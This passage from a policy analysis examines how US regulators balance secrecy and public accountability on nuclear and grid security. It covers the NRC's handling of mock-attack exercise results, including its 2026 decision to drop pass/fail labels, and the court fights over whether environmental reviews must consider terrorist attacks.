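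The "road map" was the study, which gave the locations. The article left them out, and its general message was not new. Wellinghoff said that he had ordered the study to check two earlier reports, from 1981 and 2012, and that it confirmed that attacks on a few places could do great damage. Officials who condemned the article for the study's dangers confused the two. Their concern about the study is reasonable. RAND found little point in hiding locations but made an exception for a hidden choke point in a power grid, and a study can reveal a choke point that none of its public sources shows on its own.

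The government then had trouble deciding how dangerous the study was. In April 2014 the inspector general's office warned that the study might contain classified information, and Power Magazine's *OIG* reported this as a finding that FERC should have classified it. In August the Department of Energy decided the study was unclassified. Its reviewers thought the predicted consequences rested on "highly unlikely assumptions", and that even if those assumptions held, parts of the grid would keep running.

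FERC's staff helped them reach that view. In 2013 the staff had presented the results as potentially devastating. When they asked for the classification decision a year later, they described the scenarios as "hypothetical" and drawn from public documents. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General observed that the staff had discredited their own analysis, "whether intended or not". Officials also feared that classifying the study would stop them from showing it to the companies that had to fix the problem. A document's classification is therefore an unreliable measure of how much it would help an attacker.

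The article cannot have helped the gunmen at Metcalf, who struck eleven months before it appeared. LaFleur's objections were predictions about what might follow its publication. The inspector general's office examined how FERC had handled its documents, not whether anyone had used the article. Showing that the publicity did good is about as hard as showing that it did harm. By February 12, 2014, four senators had written to FERC about the grid's physical security, and LaFleur (2014), in *Acting Chairman Cheryl A. LaFleur Statement*, replied that FERC was sharing confidential information with the grid's owners and operators. The article did not prompt that exchange, which took place before it was published.

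### What years without an attack can show

The Federation of American Scientists has pointed out that unclassified NRC reports on plant security, some of them "quite graphic and detailed", were available in public reading rooms for decades. No terrorist caused a release of radiation from an American reactor in that time, though this does not prove that the reports were harmless.

A calculation with invented numbers suggests how weak that evidence is. Suppose that a serious attack would happen once in 100 years on average without public documents, and that the documents, if they help attackers, double the rate. If attacks happen independently at an average rate of *r* a year, the chance of no attack in *t* years is e^(−*rt*).

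| Average rate without public documents | Chance of 25 quiet years if documents make no difference | Chance if documents double the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 years | 78% | 61% |
| Once in 25 years | 37% | 14% |

Someone who initially saw a 50% chance that the documents were harmless should raise that only to about 56% after 25 years without an attack, if attacks are as rare as in the first row. At the second row's rate, she could raise it to 73%. The absence of attacks is weaker evidence when attacks are rarer. For the same reason, the absence of a successful attack since the NRC began withdrawing documents in 2001 is hardly any evidence that the withdrawals worked.

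Silence from officials is somewhat more informative. An agency that wants to keep documents secret has a good reason to mention any case where a public document helped an attacker, so if it never mentions one, such cases may be rare. But it might withhold a real case to protect the source who revealed it.

The Government Accountability Office looked for damage from the release of a document declaring US civilian nuclear activities and found none, according to FAS. Months later some officials still opposed public access, but for reasons unrelated to terrorism. One thought the document might put American uranium enrichment companies at a commercial disadvantage. Another feared that other countries would see how cursory US reporting was and copy it.

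The NRC could use the mock attacks it already stages to test how much the withheld drawings would help an attacker. One team would plan an attack using only public documents and what its members can see from the road, and another would plan the same attack with the drawings as well. If the second team did no better over a fair number of exercises, the NRC would have a reason to release some of the drawings. If it did much better, the NRC could tell the public so without releasing them.

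## Published results of mock attacks on nuclear plants

The mock attacks are the closest thing the public has to evidence that a plant's guards could defeat attackers. Until 2004, the NRC published a fair amount about each plant's security performance. Since then, the public has had mostly national totals, and in April 2026 the NRC decided to stop classifying exercises as successes or failures.

### What the NRC published before August 2004

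Before September 11, 2001, the NRC published almost everything about its security inspections except Safeguards Information and other specifically protected details, according to its 2008 background paper, *Possible Improvements to the Level of Openness and Transparency of Information*. The NRC's website summarized the security findings at each plant, so anyone could compare plants. Inspection schedules were also public.

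In comments to the NRC, the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS 2008) called it "well-known" that mock intruders destroyed an entire target set in a high percentage of the tests before the September 11 attacks, but it gave no figure. A high rate of losses by the guards could mean that the plants had weak defences, that the tests were hard, or both.

According to UCS, the NRC twice considered whether its security grades would help a saboteur, and both times decided they were safe to publish. It first considered this around 1999, when it was designing the Reactor Oversight Process, its system for inspecting and grading plants, and again after it took down its website in 2001.

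In 2002, the NRC gave the Vermont Yankee plant a yellow finding for security, the second most serious grade on a scale of green, white, yellow and red. The public entry listed "response strategy weaknesses" as the cause without describing them. According to the entry, an NRC specialist had confirmed that the plant was maintaining its compensatory measures, the stopgaps a plant uses until it has made a permanent repair.

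### The 2004 withdrawal

In March 2004 the commissioners considered several options, including a return to the old practice. They decided to keep inspecting and grading security but to publish none of the results, and the staff carried this out in August. Chairman Nils Diaz said in a press release that the commission had "deliberated for many months" on the balance between openness and the risk of misuse (NRC, 2004).

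Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, asked what had prompted the decision. Tracy (2004), who ran the NRC's division of nuclear security, replied that the agency had recognized "in hindsight" that much of what it used to publish could reasonably help attackers. He mentioned no incident or specific intelligence. He confirmed that the information was neither classified nor Safeguards Information.

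The NRC left the results up to the first quarter of 2004 on its website. Tracy explained that people had already had access to them, and that their age and the repairs made since should have reduced their value to an attacker. Later results would also age, so the NRC could have cited the second reason to keep publishing after a delay of a year or two, but it did not.

UCS suspected the commissioners had another motive, which was to avoid bad press if the guards kept losing after the NRC restarted its full exercise programme that November. It also complained that the commission had never publicly given its reasons. This is a little unfair, because Diaz and Tracy did give a reason, but neither explained why the two earlier reviews had been wrong. The timing fits UCS's suspicion, but it also fits the official explanation, because more frequent exercises would have produced more information about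 current weaknesses.

### What came back, and what critics wanted

The NRC reversed part of the decision over the next three years. In April 2006 the commissioners agreed to publish the cover letters of security inspection reports, as long as they gave no specifics about any finding. The NRC also published the manual chapter that explains how it assesses security at reactors. In 2007 it began to say more about findings that involved wider problems, such as human performance. The reports themselves and the inspection schedules stayed secret.

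In 2008 the NRC asked the public how it could be more open, and UCS wanted the security grades back on the website. When inspectors find a weakness, the plant must correct it or compensate for it immediately. UCS's best argument was that publishing the finding should do little harm if the compensatory measure works. If the NRC is afraid to publish, UCS argued, it is conceding that the measure has little value and that the plant depends on attackers not knowing about the weakness.

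This is a strong argument against keeping a finding secret for years, but a weaker one against keeping it secret for the first few weeks, when an attacker could still benefit somewhat from knowing that two tired guards are covering for a broken alarm. It also doesn't account for other plants that have the same alarm.

UCS also said that investors noticed when a plant's safety grades got worse, which gave the owner a reason to fix problems quickly, and that hiding the security grades removed this pressure. It thought companies were applying the secrecy rules inconsistently. In December 2007 the NRC publicly asked its licensees five questions about whether their guards were staying attentive. Exelon, a large owner of nuclear plants, let the public read all its answers, while the Tennessee Valley Authority withheld even its cover letter. UCS concluded that one of them must have misapplied the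 rules. It proposed that a temporary panel with security clearances check such decisions by comparing the NRC's public reports with the secret ones.

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2008), a nonprofit that investigates misconduct in the federal government, called the NRC's annual report "meaningless to the public" because it did not name the plants. Someone living near the Indian Point reactors in New York, for example, could not find out how that plant had done. When guards lost an exercise, POGO wanted the NRC to publish the result, whether the attackers had reached the target set, what damage could have followed, why the guards failed and how the plant had fixed the problem. Publishing the reasons for a failure would be the riskiest of these disclosures, since another plant might have the same fault.

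POGO cited Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory, as evidence that publicity works. Mock attackers had recently gained access to highly enriched uranium and plutonium there. POGO wrote that the Department of Energy ordered improvements across its sites after a news magazine reported the failure. The article may have prompted the improvements, but the department itself had called the result "catastrophic" and might have ordered them anyway.

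POGO also doubted that the NRC's exercises were hard enough. It said that plants knew of an exercise six to eight months ahead, chose which guards would take part, and knew the time of the attack to within two or three hours. One of its staff had attended more than 50 exercises at the Energy Department's weapons sites and had seen many failures, some serious, so POGO found it hard to believe that the NRC had so few findings. But POGO said that the weapons sites had to be ready for much larger attacks. Guards who face an easier test should lose less often, so the NRC's lower number of findings is weak evidence that it was missing or hiding failures.

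### What Congress gets and what the public gets

The commissioners started the annual report to replace the results they withdrew in 2004, and the Energy Policy Act made it compulsory in 2005. Under section 170D of the Atomic Energy Act, the classified and unclassified versions both go to one committee in each house of Congress and must describe "the results of each security response evaluation" and any relevant corrective action the licensee took.

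The public version of the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for 2025 gives totals and leaves the details of each finding and exercise to a separate enclosure. The law refers to a classified version, but this enclosure bears a weaker label, "Official Use Only—Security-Related Information". The public version names River Bend in Louisiana because that plant's inspection was delayed until 2026, and it names no other plant in connection with the year's exercises.

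A table on the NRC's website, the action matrix, gives a little more information about individual plants. It marks a plant's security findings as either green or "greater-than-green". The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for 2023 explains that the agency doesn't disclose whether a greater-than-green finding is white, yellow or red, to avoid giving an adversary "potentially useful information" about weaknesses.

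This is an awkward compromise. An attacker choosing between plants can see which one has had a serious problem. A neighbour can see it too, but she can't tell whether its significance was "low-to-moderate" or "high", which is probably what she would ask first. The 2002 Vermont Yankee entry gave both the colour and the general subject. The NRC recorded two greater-than-green security findings in 2023, one in 2024 and none in 2025.

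### The results for 2025

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security inspections | 184 | 180 | 162 |
| Findings | 168 | 123 | 64 |
| Cybersecurity findings at power plants | 94 | 56 | 41 |
| Exercises held | 35 | 38 | 33 |
| Effective | 33 | 34 | 30 |
| Indeterminate | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ineffective | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The number of findings fell by almost half in 2025. A federal government shutdown from October 1 to November 12 interrupted inspections, but their number fell by only a tenth. Findings per inspection fell from 0.68 to 0.40.

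The NRC's two other reasons are that inspectors found fewer faults in cybersecurity, access control and equipment, and that the agency has shifted towards "more risk-informed, performance-based" inspection. In June 2025 it told inspectors to carry out only the minimum number of checks in each procedure, unless a plant was doing badly.

Power plants had 60 fewer findings than in the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for 2024, and cybersecurity accounted for only 15 of the 60. Findings on equipment fell from ten to one, but inspectors also completed the equipment inspection only 15 times, compared with 34 the year before. Plants may well have improved, but the totals don't show how much of the drop came from better security and how much from fewer inspections.

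The NRC carried out 18 inspections, 17 at power plants and one at a fuel factory, and planned two mock attack exercises for each. Bad weather cancelled two exercises and the shutdown cancelled one, leaving 33.

An exercise is effective if the guards carry out the plant's defence plan successfully. It is marginal if they save the target set as a whole but the attackers "destroy" part of it first. At Alder Point, the target set might be a pump, its backup and a power supply, and an exercise would be marginal if the attackers "destroyed" the pump before the guards stopped them. An exercise is ineffective if the licensee fails to show that it can carry out its plan. It is indeterminate if something unusual distorts it so badly that nobody can tell which side won. Guards can cause this by winning in a way that the defence plan did not anticipate.

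### Why a lost exercise gets the lowest grade

Ineffective exercises are rare, according to the 2025 report:

| Year | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ineffective exercises | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

All eight led to green findings, which means "very low" significance. This seems strange because the same report describes the exercises as the most realistic evaluation of a plant's defences "short of an actual attack". People living near a plant might expect at least a yellow finding when its guards fail such a test.

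The colour comes from a special procedure that the NRC uses for exercises. In *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program*, a paper that the head of the agency's staff sent to the commissioners, King (2026) describes a green finding as the normal result of an ineffective exercise. King also points out that exercises are artificial, with time-outs and simulated weapons that can distort how well the guards do. The plant must deal promptly with any serious weakness, and the NRC takes no further action on a green finding once the plant has corrected the problem.

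The colour mostly describes what the NRC will do next and is a poor guide to what would have happened in a real attack. "Very low significance" may be a fair description of a gap that the plant closed the same week, even though the mock attackers had already beaten the plan.

The colours also make it hard to find out which plants' guards lost a mock attack. Inspectors made five findings at power plants during the 2025 exercise inspections, and presumably two of them were for the ineffective exercises. Both of those exercises must have been at power plants, because fuel factories do not get colours. If the cover letter for Alder Point mentioned a finding, someone living nearby could not tell whether the guards had lost or the inspectors had objected to something else.

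### What two in 33 can support

Two losses in 33 exercises is a loss rate of about 6%. If the exercises were independent and each had the same chance of a loss, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.7% to 20%. At a true rate of 20%, two or fewer losses would occur in about one year in 40, as would two or more at a true rate of 0.7%. One year's results are therefore compatible both with guards who hardly ever lose and with guards who lose one time in five.

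Three years of results give a better estimate and cover nearly every plant, because the NRC visits each one once every three years. From 2023 to 2025, three of 106 exercises were ineffective, or 2.8%, and the same calculation gives a range of about 0.6% to 8%. The rise from none in 2024 to two in 2025 means very little, because if ineffective exercises happened at random, at an average of one a year, about a quarter of years would have two or more.

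The two exercises at each plant are not independent, though, because they involve the same site and defence plan. If one goes badly, the other is more likely to as well, so 33 exercises provide less evidence than 33 independent ones would, and the true range is wider. The NRC also counts repeat tests. Its total of effective exercises for 2023 included a re-inspection, so a plant that does badly and then passes can be counted under both results.

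In nearly all recent exercises, guards who knew that a test was coming beat a force within the design basis threat, in scenarios that the NRC had written to probe their weak points. This seems much better than the record before 2001, but the two are hard to compare because UCS's "high percentage" is vague and the NRC has changed the exercises a good deal since then.

The figures can't be converted into the probability that a real attack would succeed. Real attackers might be more numerous than the NRC assumes, or less competent than the mock force, and they would not give the plant advance notice. The average is also a poor guide to any one plant. A 3% rate of losses could mean that every plant has a small chance of losing, or that most plants almost never lose and a few are weak. The two cases would call for different responses.

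### The decision of April 2026

The NRC had already been cutting back the exercises. In May 2024 the commissioners approved a plan to run one exercise instead of two at each plant every three years, and to watch one that the licensee ran. The plan took effect on January 1, 2026. A month later King proposed changing it in response to President Trump's order to revise the agency's rules.

He wanted to return to two NRC exercises per visit. He argued that a single exercise might end quickly or test only one line of attack, and that most of the guards might hardly take part.

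King also wanted the NRC to stop calling exercises effective or ineffective, and a loss would no longer count by itself as a finding. Inspectors would still record what went wrong, and the plant would still have to correct it. King wrote that the labels had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and led to disputes over the planning of scenarios. The change would save about two hours of paperwork per case. The NRC would also have to revise the format of the annual report to Congress, since there would be no formal outcomes to include.

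Finally, King proposed letting a licensee write its own scenario. The NRC would choose the target sets, the lines of attack, and the weapons and tactics. The licensee would turn these into a detailed plan for the NRC to approve.

The commissioners accepted the second and third proposals in early April but rejected the first, so the NRC will run one exercise per plant. They also went further than King had asked by deciding that, after the current cycle ends in 2028, the NRC will only watch a single exercise that the licensee conducts. According to Safford, who sent their decision to the staff, the commissioners want a plan for the change by June 2028. They also told the staff to look for unintended consequences of no longer supplying the mock attackers and the laser equipment that simulates gunfire.

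King announced two further changes that did not need a vote. The staff would evaluate an industry-designed scoring system that would limit how many features of the design basis threat an exercise could combine. They would also stop testing some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as getting in through narrow unattended openings. King conceded that people might think the exercises no longer tested the full threat. At the least, results from before and after these changes will be hard to compare.

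### Reasons for and against

The NRC argues that the new exercises will be more instructive. Jeremy Groom, the acting head of its reactor office, told the American Nuclear Society that licensees "know their facilities better than we do", so their involvement would make the scenarios more realistic. He thought that without the labels both sides would concentrate on what they could learn, and he stressed that the NRC would still pick the target. The agency also wants to save effort, and its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) says the new security inspections as a whole will need about half the resources of the old ones.

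The industry largely agreed. The staff had gathered the industry's views at what King's paper calls "closed public meetings" and from a letter by the Nuclear Energy Institute. Industry representatives said that dropping "pass/fail" outcomes would promote "a more constructive oversight model". Some opposed King's proposed return to two NRC exercises because they saw it as an increase in oversight, and the commissioners sided with them on this.

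Edwin Lyman called the decision "a major failure of the federal government's responsibility" to protect people from nuclear terrorism. In UCS's *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence*, he predicted that a "stage-managed event" would replace the independent inspections.

King's own list of drawbacks is milder but overlaps with this. It includes scenarios of uneven quality and two possible perceptions, that tests are not independent when licensees help to design them and that plants are less accountable because losing is no longer a violation. He recommends clear communication to address the doubts about independence. The accountability problem seems to be more than a perception. Under Bovens's definition, an actor is accountable only if it may face consequences, and a green finding was already a very mild consequence.

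The argument about learning has some merit. People who expect a grade tend to argue about the grading, and plant managers who fear a bad one have reason to prefer easy scenarios. Inspectors may also find more weaknesses if guards are willing to point them out. These are reasons the NRC might stop punishing plants for losing mock attacks, but they don't explain why it should stop counting the losses.

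A licensee knows its site well enough to pick the scenario that would be hardest for its guards, or the one that would be easiest. How realistic its scenarios are will depend on how firmly the NRC uses its power to reject them, and the public will not see the scenarios.

Section 170D still requires the NRC to conduct security evaluations that include mock attacks at least once every three years, and to mitigate conflicts of interest. The agency's lawyers had no legal objection to King's paper, but that paper kept the NRC in charge of the exercises. The NRC must also still describe the results of each evaluation to Congress, whatever terms it uses. It could, for example, report how often the attackers completed a target set. This would describe the exercise without judging the plant, and it would let readers continue the series that began with one loss in 2018.

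The commissioners also told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if they saw "significant declines or adverse trends". The staff may be able to spot a decline from their own records. Outsiders will find it harder, because fewer inspection hours and the end of findings for lost exercises will both tend to lower the published totals. One commissioner acknowledged a similar effect when voting on a companion paper about reactor inspections in general. In comments published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the commissioner wrote that the paper's changes would "likely reduce the number of Green findings" in public inspection reports but would not make oversight less effective.

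The NRC has begun carrying out the decision, separately from the security rule it proposed that June. It issued a new force-on-force procedure on June 5, 2026, according to a notice in its inspection manual, NRC (2026), and planned for most of its wider inspection changes to take effect on July 1. Groom had said the new way of describing outcomes would be introduced within months, without waiting for 2028. The report on 2025 may therefore be the last to cover a full year of exercises under the old labels.

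## Terrorism in licensing hearings and in court

National totals do not answer the Alder Point neighbour's questions about her site, and the NRC is free to ignore those questions. US law gives her two ways to make it respond to a claim about a particular site. She can become an intervenor, a person or group admitted as a party to contest a licence in an NRC hearing, or she can insist that the NRC study how licensing the site would affect the environment. Since 2001, people have used both to ask what a terrorist attack would do, and federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether the NRC must answer.

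### Two ways to force an answer

Under section 189(a) of the Atomic Energy Act, any person "whose interest may be affected" by a licensing decision has a right to a hearing. A three-person Atomic Safety and Licensing Board hears the case first. The commissioners can review its decision, and a federal appeals court can review theirs.

To be admitted to the hearing, the neighbour needs at least one admissible contention, a specific claim she wants to argue. The Ninth Circuit's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) lists the requirements. She has to identify a particular dispute of law or fact, support it with references and expert opinion, and show that it is material and within the scope of the proceeding. She can't challenge the NRC's rules, so she can't argue that the design basis threat is too small. She could argue that Alder Point's security plan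 breaks the existing rule, but the plan is Safeguards Information, and she would find it hard to describe a specific flaw in it without having read it.

The second route is the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA). Before a federal agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, it must write a detailed environmental impact statement. If it expects no significant effect, it can write a shorter environmental assessment explaining why. NEPA governs only how the agency decides, so the agency may approve a harmful project as long as it has considered the harm first.

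The two laws also differ in what they require the NRC to disclose. The Atomic Energy Act does not specify what a hearing must include, and courts have mostly let the NRC decide that through its procedural rules. NEPA requires the agency to release its environmental impact statement to the public at large, except for anything the Freedom of Information Act lets it withhold. But NEPA does not provide its own hearing, so people who think an NRC environmental study is wrong have to challenge it in an Atomic Energy Act hearing.

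NEPA's big attraction for people worried about terrorism was that an environmental review could cover how a successful attack would affect the land and people nearby. The security rules deal with whether the guards would defeat the attackers.

### The NRC's four reasons in Private Fuel Storage

Private Fuel Storage wanted to store used reactor fuel on the Skull Valley Goshute reservation in Utah. After September 11, 2001, the State of Utah, already an intervenor, asked the licensing board to consider a suicide attack with a fully loaded jumbo jet. The board refused but referred the question to the NRC's commissioners. They answered it on December 18, 2002, in *Private Fuel Storage L.L.C* (2002), known as CLI-02-25, and applied the same answer to three other cases that day. By then Utah had dropped its Atomic Energy Act claim and was asking the NRC to assume that an attack would happen and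 study the consequences.

The commissioners gave four reasons why NEPA did not require this, and said that each was enough by itself.

The first was that NEPA covers only effects that an agency's decision can reasonably be said to cause, and the commissioners thought a terrorist's decision to crash a plane into the site was too far removed from their decision to license it. They wrote that if they had to study such an attack, federal agencies would have to do the same for thousands of highways, dams and bridges.

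The second reason was that nobody could determine the risk. The NRC treats risk as probability multiplied by consequences, and it had no method for estimating the probability that terrorists would attack a particular site. It contrasted terrorism with earthquakes and storms, which are reasonably predictable from geological data and weather records. The commissioners still guessed that the probability was "actually minuscule", because the site was remote, the casks were strong and airline security had improved. Those observations are sensible, but they are the kind of qualitative assessment that the commissioners had called highly speculative a page earlier.

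The third was that NEPA does not require agencies to analyse the worst case. A federal regulation had required this until 1986, when the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that then wrote the general rules for NEPA reviews, dropped the requirement. The Supreme Court approved the change three years later. A worst-case analysis never ends, because anyone can think of a worse disaster by adding one more thing that goes wrong. The commissioners thought Utah was asking for such an analysis without calling it one.

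Only the fourth reason was about secrecy. NEPA reviews are public, and a serious review of terrorism would have to discuss where a site is vulnerable and how its defenders would stop an attack. The commissioners wanted such information "in as few hands as practicable", and section 147 required them to protect much of it. They noted that in 1967 their predecessors at the Atomic Energy Commission had refused to hear evidence about sabotage at a planned reactor in Florida, partly for the same reason.

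The commissioners also rejected the idea of doing the study and keeping it secret, which would be the obvious reply to the fourth reason. They said they were already studying terrorism from "nearly every conceivable angle" under the Atomic Energy Act, so a secret environmental review would add nothing, and that even confidential hearings would make leaks more likely.

### Weinberger: a duty to analyse without a duty to publish

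The idea of a secret environmental review comes from *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1981. The Navy had built 48 earth-covered magazines on Oahu that could hold nuclear weapons. It would neither confirm nor deny that they did, because that information was classified. A local group sued for an environmental impact statement. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, told the Navy to publish a "hypothetical" statement that would discuss the dangers of storing nuclear weapons there without admitting that it stored any.

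The justices reversed this ruling and distinguished two duties under NEPA. An agency must consider the environment when it makes a decision, and it must inform the public. The second duty is subject to the Freedom of Information Act, so an agency may not have to disclose its environmental analysis but must still do it. If the Navy proposed to store nuclear weapons on Oahu, it would have to consider the environmental consequences even if the public never saw the results.

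The Navy's obligation was difficult to enforce. The justices held that whether the Navy had complied was "beyond judicial scrutiny", because a court could not find out without exposing the secret. In Bovens's terms, the Navy had an obligation but no forum outside the government. Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Brennan, agreed with the result but stressed that an agency must still release any part of its study that it can separate from the secrets. His opinion is more useful to the neighbours of a nuclear plant, because the plant's existence is no secret and much of any study of it could be published.

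### Diablo Canyon and the 2006 ruling

In December 2001 Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) applied to store used fuel in steel canisters inside concrete casks at Diablo Canyon, its nuclear plant on the Californian coast. The plan had room for 140 casks. The existing storage would be full in 2006, and the two reactors could not keep running after that without more space for used fuel. The local group San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, the Sierra Club and a resident, Peg Pinard, sought a hearing. They wanted the NRC to study the environmental effects of a terrorist attack. The NRC refused for the same four reasons it had given in the Utah case, and its 26-page environmental assessment of 2003 mentioned terrorism only to explain why the NRC had not studied it.

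When the groups appealed, California and three other states filed as friends of the court. A brief on the California Attorney General's website calls the NRC's reasons "factually erroneous and legally insufficient". In June 2006 the Ninth Circuit largely agreed, addressing the NRC's four reasons in order.

The judges said that the NRC had used the wrong test for causation. They described causation as a chain of three events: a federal decision, a change in the physical environment, and an effect on people. The NRC's main precedent, about whether restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island would harm the mental health of frightened residents, concerned the last link. Diablo Canyon concerned the first link, between the licence and an attack, so the judges asked only whether an attack was so "remote and highly speculative" that the NRC could ignore it. They thought it clearly wasn't. The NRC's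 claim in court that terrorism was too remote to consider contradicted its public assurances that it took the threat seriously, and it was in the middle of what it called a top-to-bottom review of security against such attacks.

In reply to the claim that the risk of an attack could not be determined, the judges said the NRC did not need a number. It could consider the likely kinds of attack, the site's weak points and how much radiation might escape, much as it already did when it wrote the design basis threat. In 1983 the NRC had itself recommended using expert judgement for hazards such as sabotage, where data were scarce.

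They called the argument about the worst case a "non sequitur". The groups wanted to know the range of likely consequences if someone attacked the casks, and a low or unknown probability does not by itself make an event the worst case.

The judges rejected the NRC's argument about secrecy, interpreting *Weinberger* to mean that sensitive information might justify changing the procedure but did not excuse the agency from the study. They added that the public can still contribute information even if it may not read the results, a point the NRC had not addressed. A group that knows of a danger can tell the NRC about it without seeing anything secret.

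The groups lost their claims under the Atomic Energy Act. They had also asked for a hearing on security at the whole Diablo Canyon complex. The judges held that a proceeding about one storage site was the wrong place for it, and that anyone who thought the security rules inadequate should ask the NRC to change them. PG&E then took the environmental ruling to the Supreme Court, which declined to hear the case.

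### The supplementary assessment and its secret sources

The NRC's staff published a revised assessment in August 2007. They compared the site with earlier studies of storage sites in general, which covered attacks by a large aircraft and by ground forces, among others. They concluded that the nearest resident would receive less than 5 rem of radiation, the yearly limit for a US nuclear worker, and in many scenarios far less or none. They could not put a number on the probability of an attack but "qualitatively assessed" it to be acceptable.

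This is considerably more than the public had before. It is also hard to use, because the staff kept back the details of each attack and the amount of radioactive material they had assumed would escape. A low dose could mean that the casks are very strong, or that the staff did not consider an attack that would break one open properly. Mothers for Peace suspected the second. Its own scenario had attackers setting fire to the fuel's zirconium cladding inside a canister and contaminating a wide area, and it inferred from the small doses that the staff had left this out. (Experts also disagree about fires in storage pools, which are a different and larger worry.)

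The group asked for the sources. The commissioners agreed in part and ordered the staff to list the documents it had relied on and the exemption that covered each. They also appointed a presiding officer to check the list and the exemptions. The group could dispute an exemption using only the list and the public record. In November 2007 the staff added six titles to the assessment's references.

It also asked for a closed hearing, in which its lawyer and expert would see the secret studies and argue about them. According to a brief that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has published, the group argued that this would let it take part while protecting national security information. The commissioners refused. They said that no benefit from further disclosure would outweigh the risk, even under a protective order (a binding instruction not to reveal what one has seen).

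In February 2011, the same three Ninth Circuit judges who had ruled in 2006 upheld the refusal to hold a closed hearing, in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. Neither statute required such a hearing, so the NRC could decide whether to hold one. *Weinberger* did not distinguish between the general public and the parties to a case, and the judges declined to do so. They accepted that the group's lawyer and expert might well have had the right clearances, but said this made no difference. The group had also weakened its case by not contesting the exemptions.

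The judges were less impressed by the NRC's claim that arguing over different attack scenarios would be "impracticable", since the agency can limit what a hearing covers. But they accepted secrecy as a reason to keep the cladding fire out of the hearing. They also accepted that the NRC had considered the group's evidence, because the staff had assured the commissioners that it knew about such fires and that the fires did not change the conclusion.

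The group had therefore won a study in 2006, but in 2011 it lost any real chance to test it. The commissioners promised to act as a check on their staff, and they could read everything. But the commission had spent years arguing that the study was unnecessary, so nobody with a reason to look for mistakes saw the full analysis.

### Oyster Creek and the opposite answer

New Jersey had meanwhile raised a similar question about Oyster Creek, an old reactor on Barnegat Bay whose owner wanted to run it for another 20 years. The state wanted the NRC to study an attack by aircraft. In March 2009 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, ruled for the NRC in *New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009).

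The court had two independent grounds. One was causation, on which it openly disagreed with the Ninth Circuit. It relied on a 2004 Supreme Court case about Mexican trucks, which held that a safety agency did not have to study the pollution from trucks it had no power to keep out of the country. The NRC likewise has no power over the airspace above a reactor. For an attack to succeed, a criminal would have to act and the agencies that guard the skies would have to fail, and the judges thought this made the causal chain too long. They also remarked that security reviews involve information the public can't see, whereas NEPA depends on openness.

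The other ground was that the NRC had already studied the risk of sabotage. Its 1996 general study for all plants seeking license renewal found that the risk was small and that the damage would be no worse than from a severe accident. New Jersey had not shown that an aircraft attack would have different effects, or how the NRC could study one better. If the state believed that Oyster Creek was unusually vulnerable, it should have asked for a waiver of the general finding.

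The second ground seems firmer because it rests on a published claim that an opponent could in principle contradict with evidence, though that would be hard without access to the secret studies. The airspace argument proves less than it appears to. The NRC can't stop a plane, but a study of an attack could bear on choices it does control, such as how far apart casks must stand and whether to put an earth bank around them. The California Energy Commission had asked about both at Diablo Canyon.

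The Third Circuit also noted that Diablo Canyon involved a new facility and Oyster Creek an existing one. That difference reduces the conflict between the rulings but doesn't remove it, and Legal Planet's *NEPA and terrorism* (2009) described the result as a circuit split. The NRC kept its own view outside the Ninth Circuit, so neighbours' right to an environmental study of terrorism depended on where they lived.

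In the western states, the 2006 ruling also applies beyond nuclear sites. In *SDNBCC v. USDOD* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that the Navy had to consider the possibility of a terrorist attack when it redeveloped four blocks of downtown San Diego, and that it had done so adequately.

### Challenging the threat rule itself

People can also challenge the design basis threat in court because it is a regulation. Public Citizen and others challenged the NRC's 2007 rule, objecting that it did not require plants to defend against attack from the air. The Ninth Circuit upheld the rule in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009). The court later cited that case for the "broad responsibility" that Congress gave the NRC to decide how to do its work, and for the principle that judges will uphold an unclear decision if they can reasonably work out how the agency reached it.

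The challengers could make their argument without secret information, because the public text showed that aircraft had been left out. A challenge to the number of attackers, which was secret, would have been much harder to support.

### What an intervenor's lawyer and expert may see

Intervenors can sometimes get Safeguards Information. The NRC's regulations define "need to know" separately for hearings. The intervenor must show that the information is necessary to raise or argue a particular contention, and that whoever will read it has the knowledge or training to use it, so a local group will usually need an outside expert. The reader must also pass the usual background checks. Classified information is harder to get, because the NRC's rules forbid access unless the agency finds that granting it would not harm the "common defense and security".

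The neighbour needs a specific contention to get the document, but she may not be able to write one without it. An expert can partly get around this by working from public sources and general engineering knowledge, roughly as Mothers for Peace did in its argument about a cladding fire.

Once they have access, the lawyer and expert can argue about the material in a closed session and in non-public papers. In public they may repeat what was already public and quote any open version of the ruling. They can't describe the secret evidence, even to members of the group they represent. It is less clear how far they may give an opinion without the evidence behind it. Saying "the plan is inadequate" reveals little, but uncorrected weaknesses are Safeguards Information, so an expert who says there is a serious gap on one side of the site has probably gone too far. The neighbour therefore has to trust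 her expert without seeing the evidence, much as she had to trust the NRC, although she did choose the expert.

The Utah storage case showed that the NRC can run a proceeding in this way. In February 2005 a licensing board decided whether F-16 jets might accidentally crash into the casks and break them open. Some of the evidence was Safeguards Information, so the board wrote a restricted decision and published an open version the same day, as its chairman explained in the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Private Fuel Storage, LLC* (2005). The commissioners had refused to consider a deliberate crash at the same site. Guard tactics and intelligence would be more sensitive than data on how a cask behaves in a crash, but the case still weakens the NRC's broader claim that hearings are incompatible with secrecy.

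### Brunsbüttel: when the secret counts against the regulator

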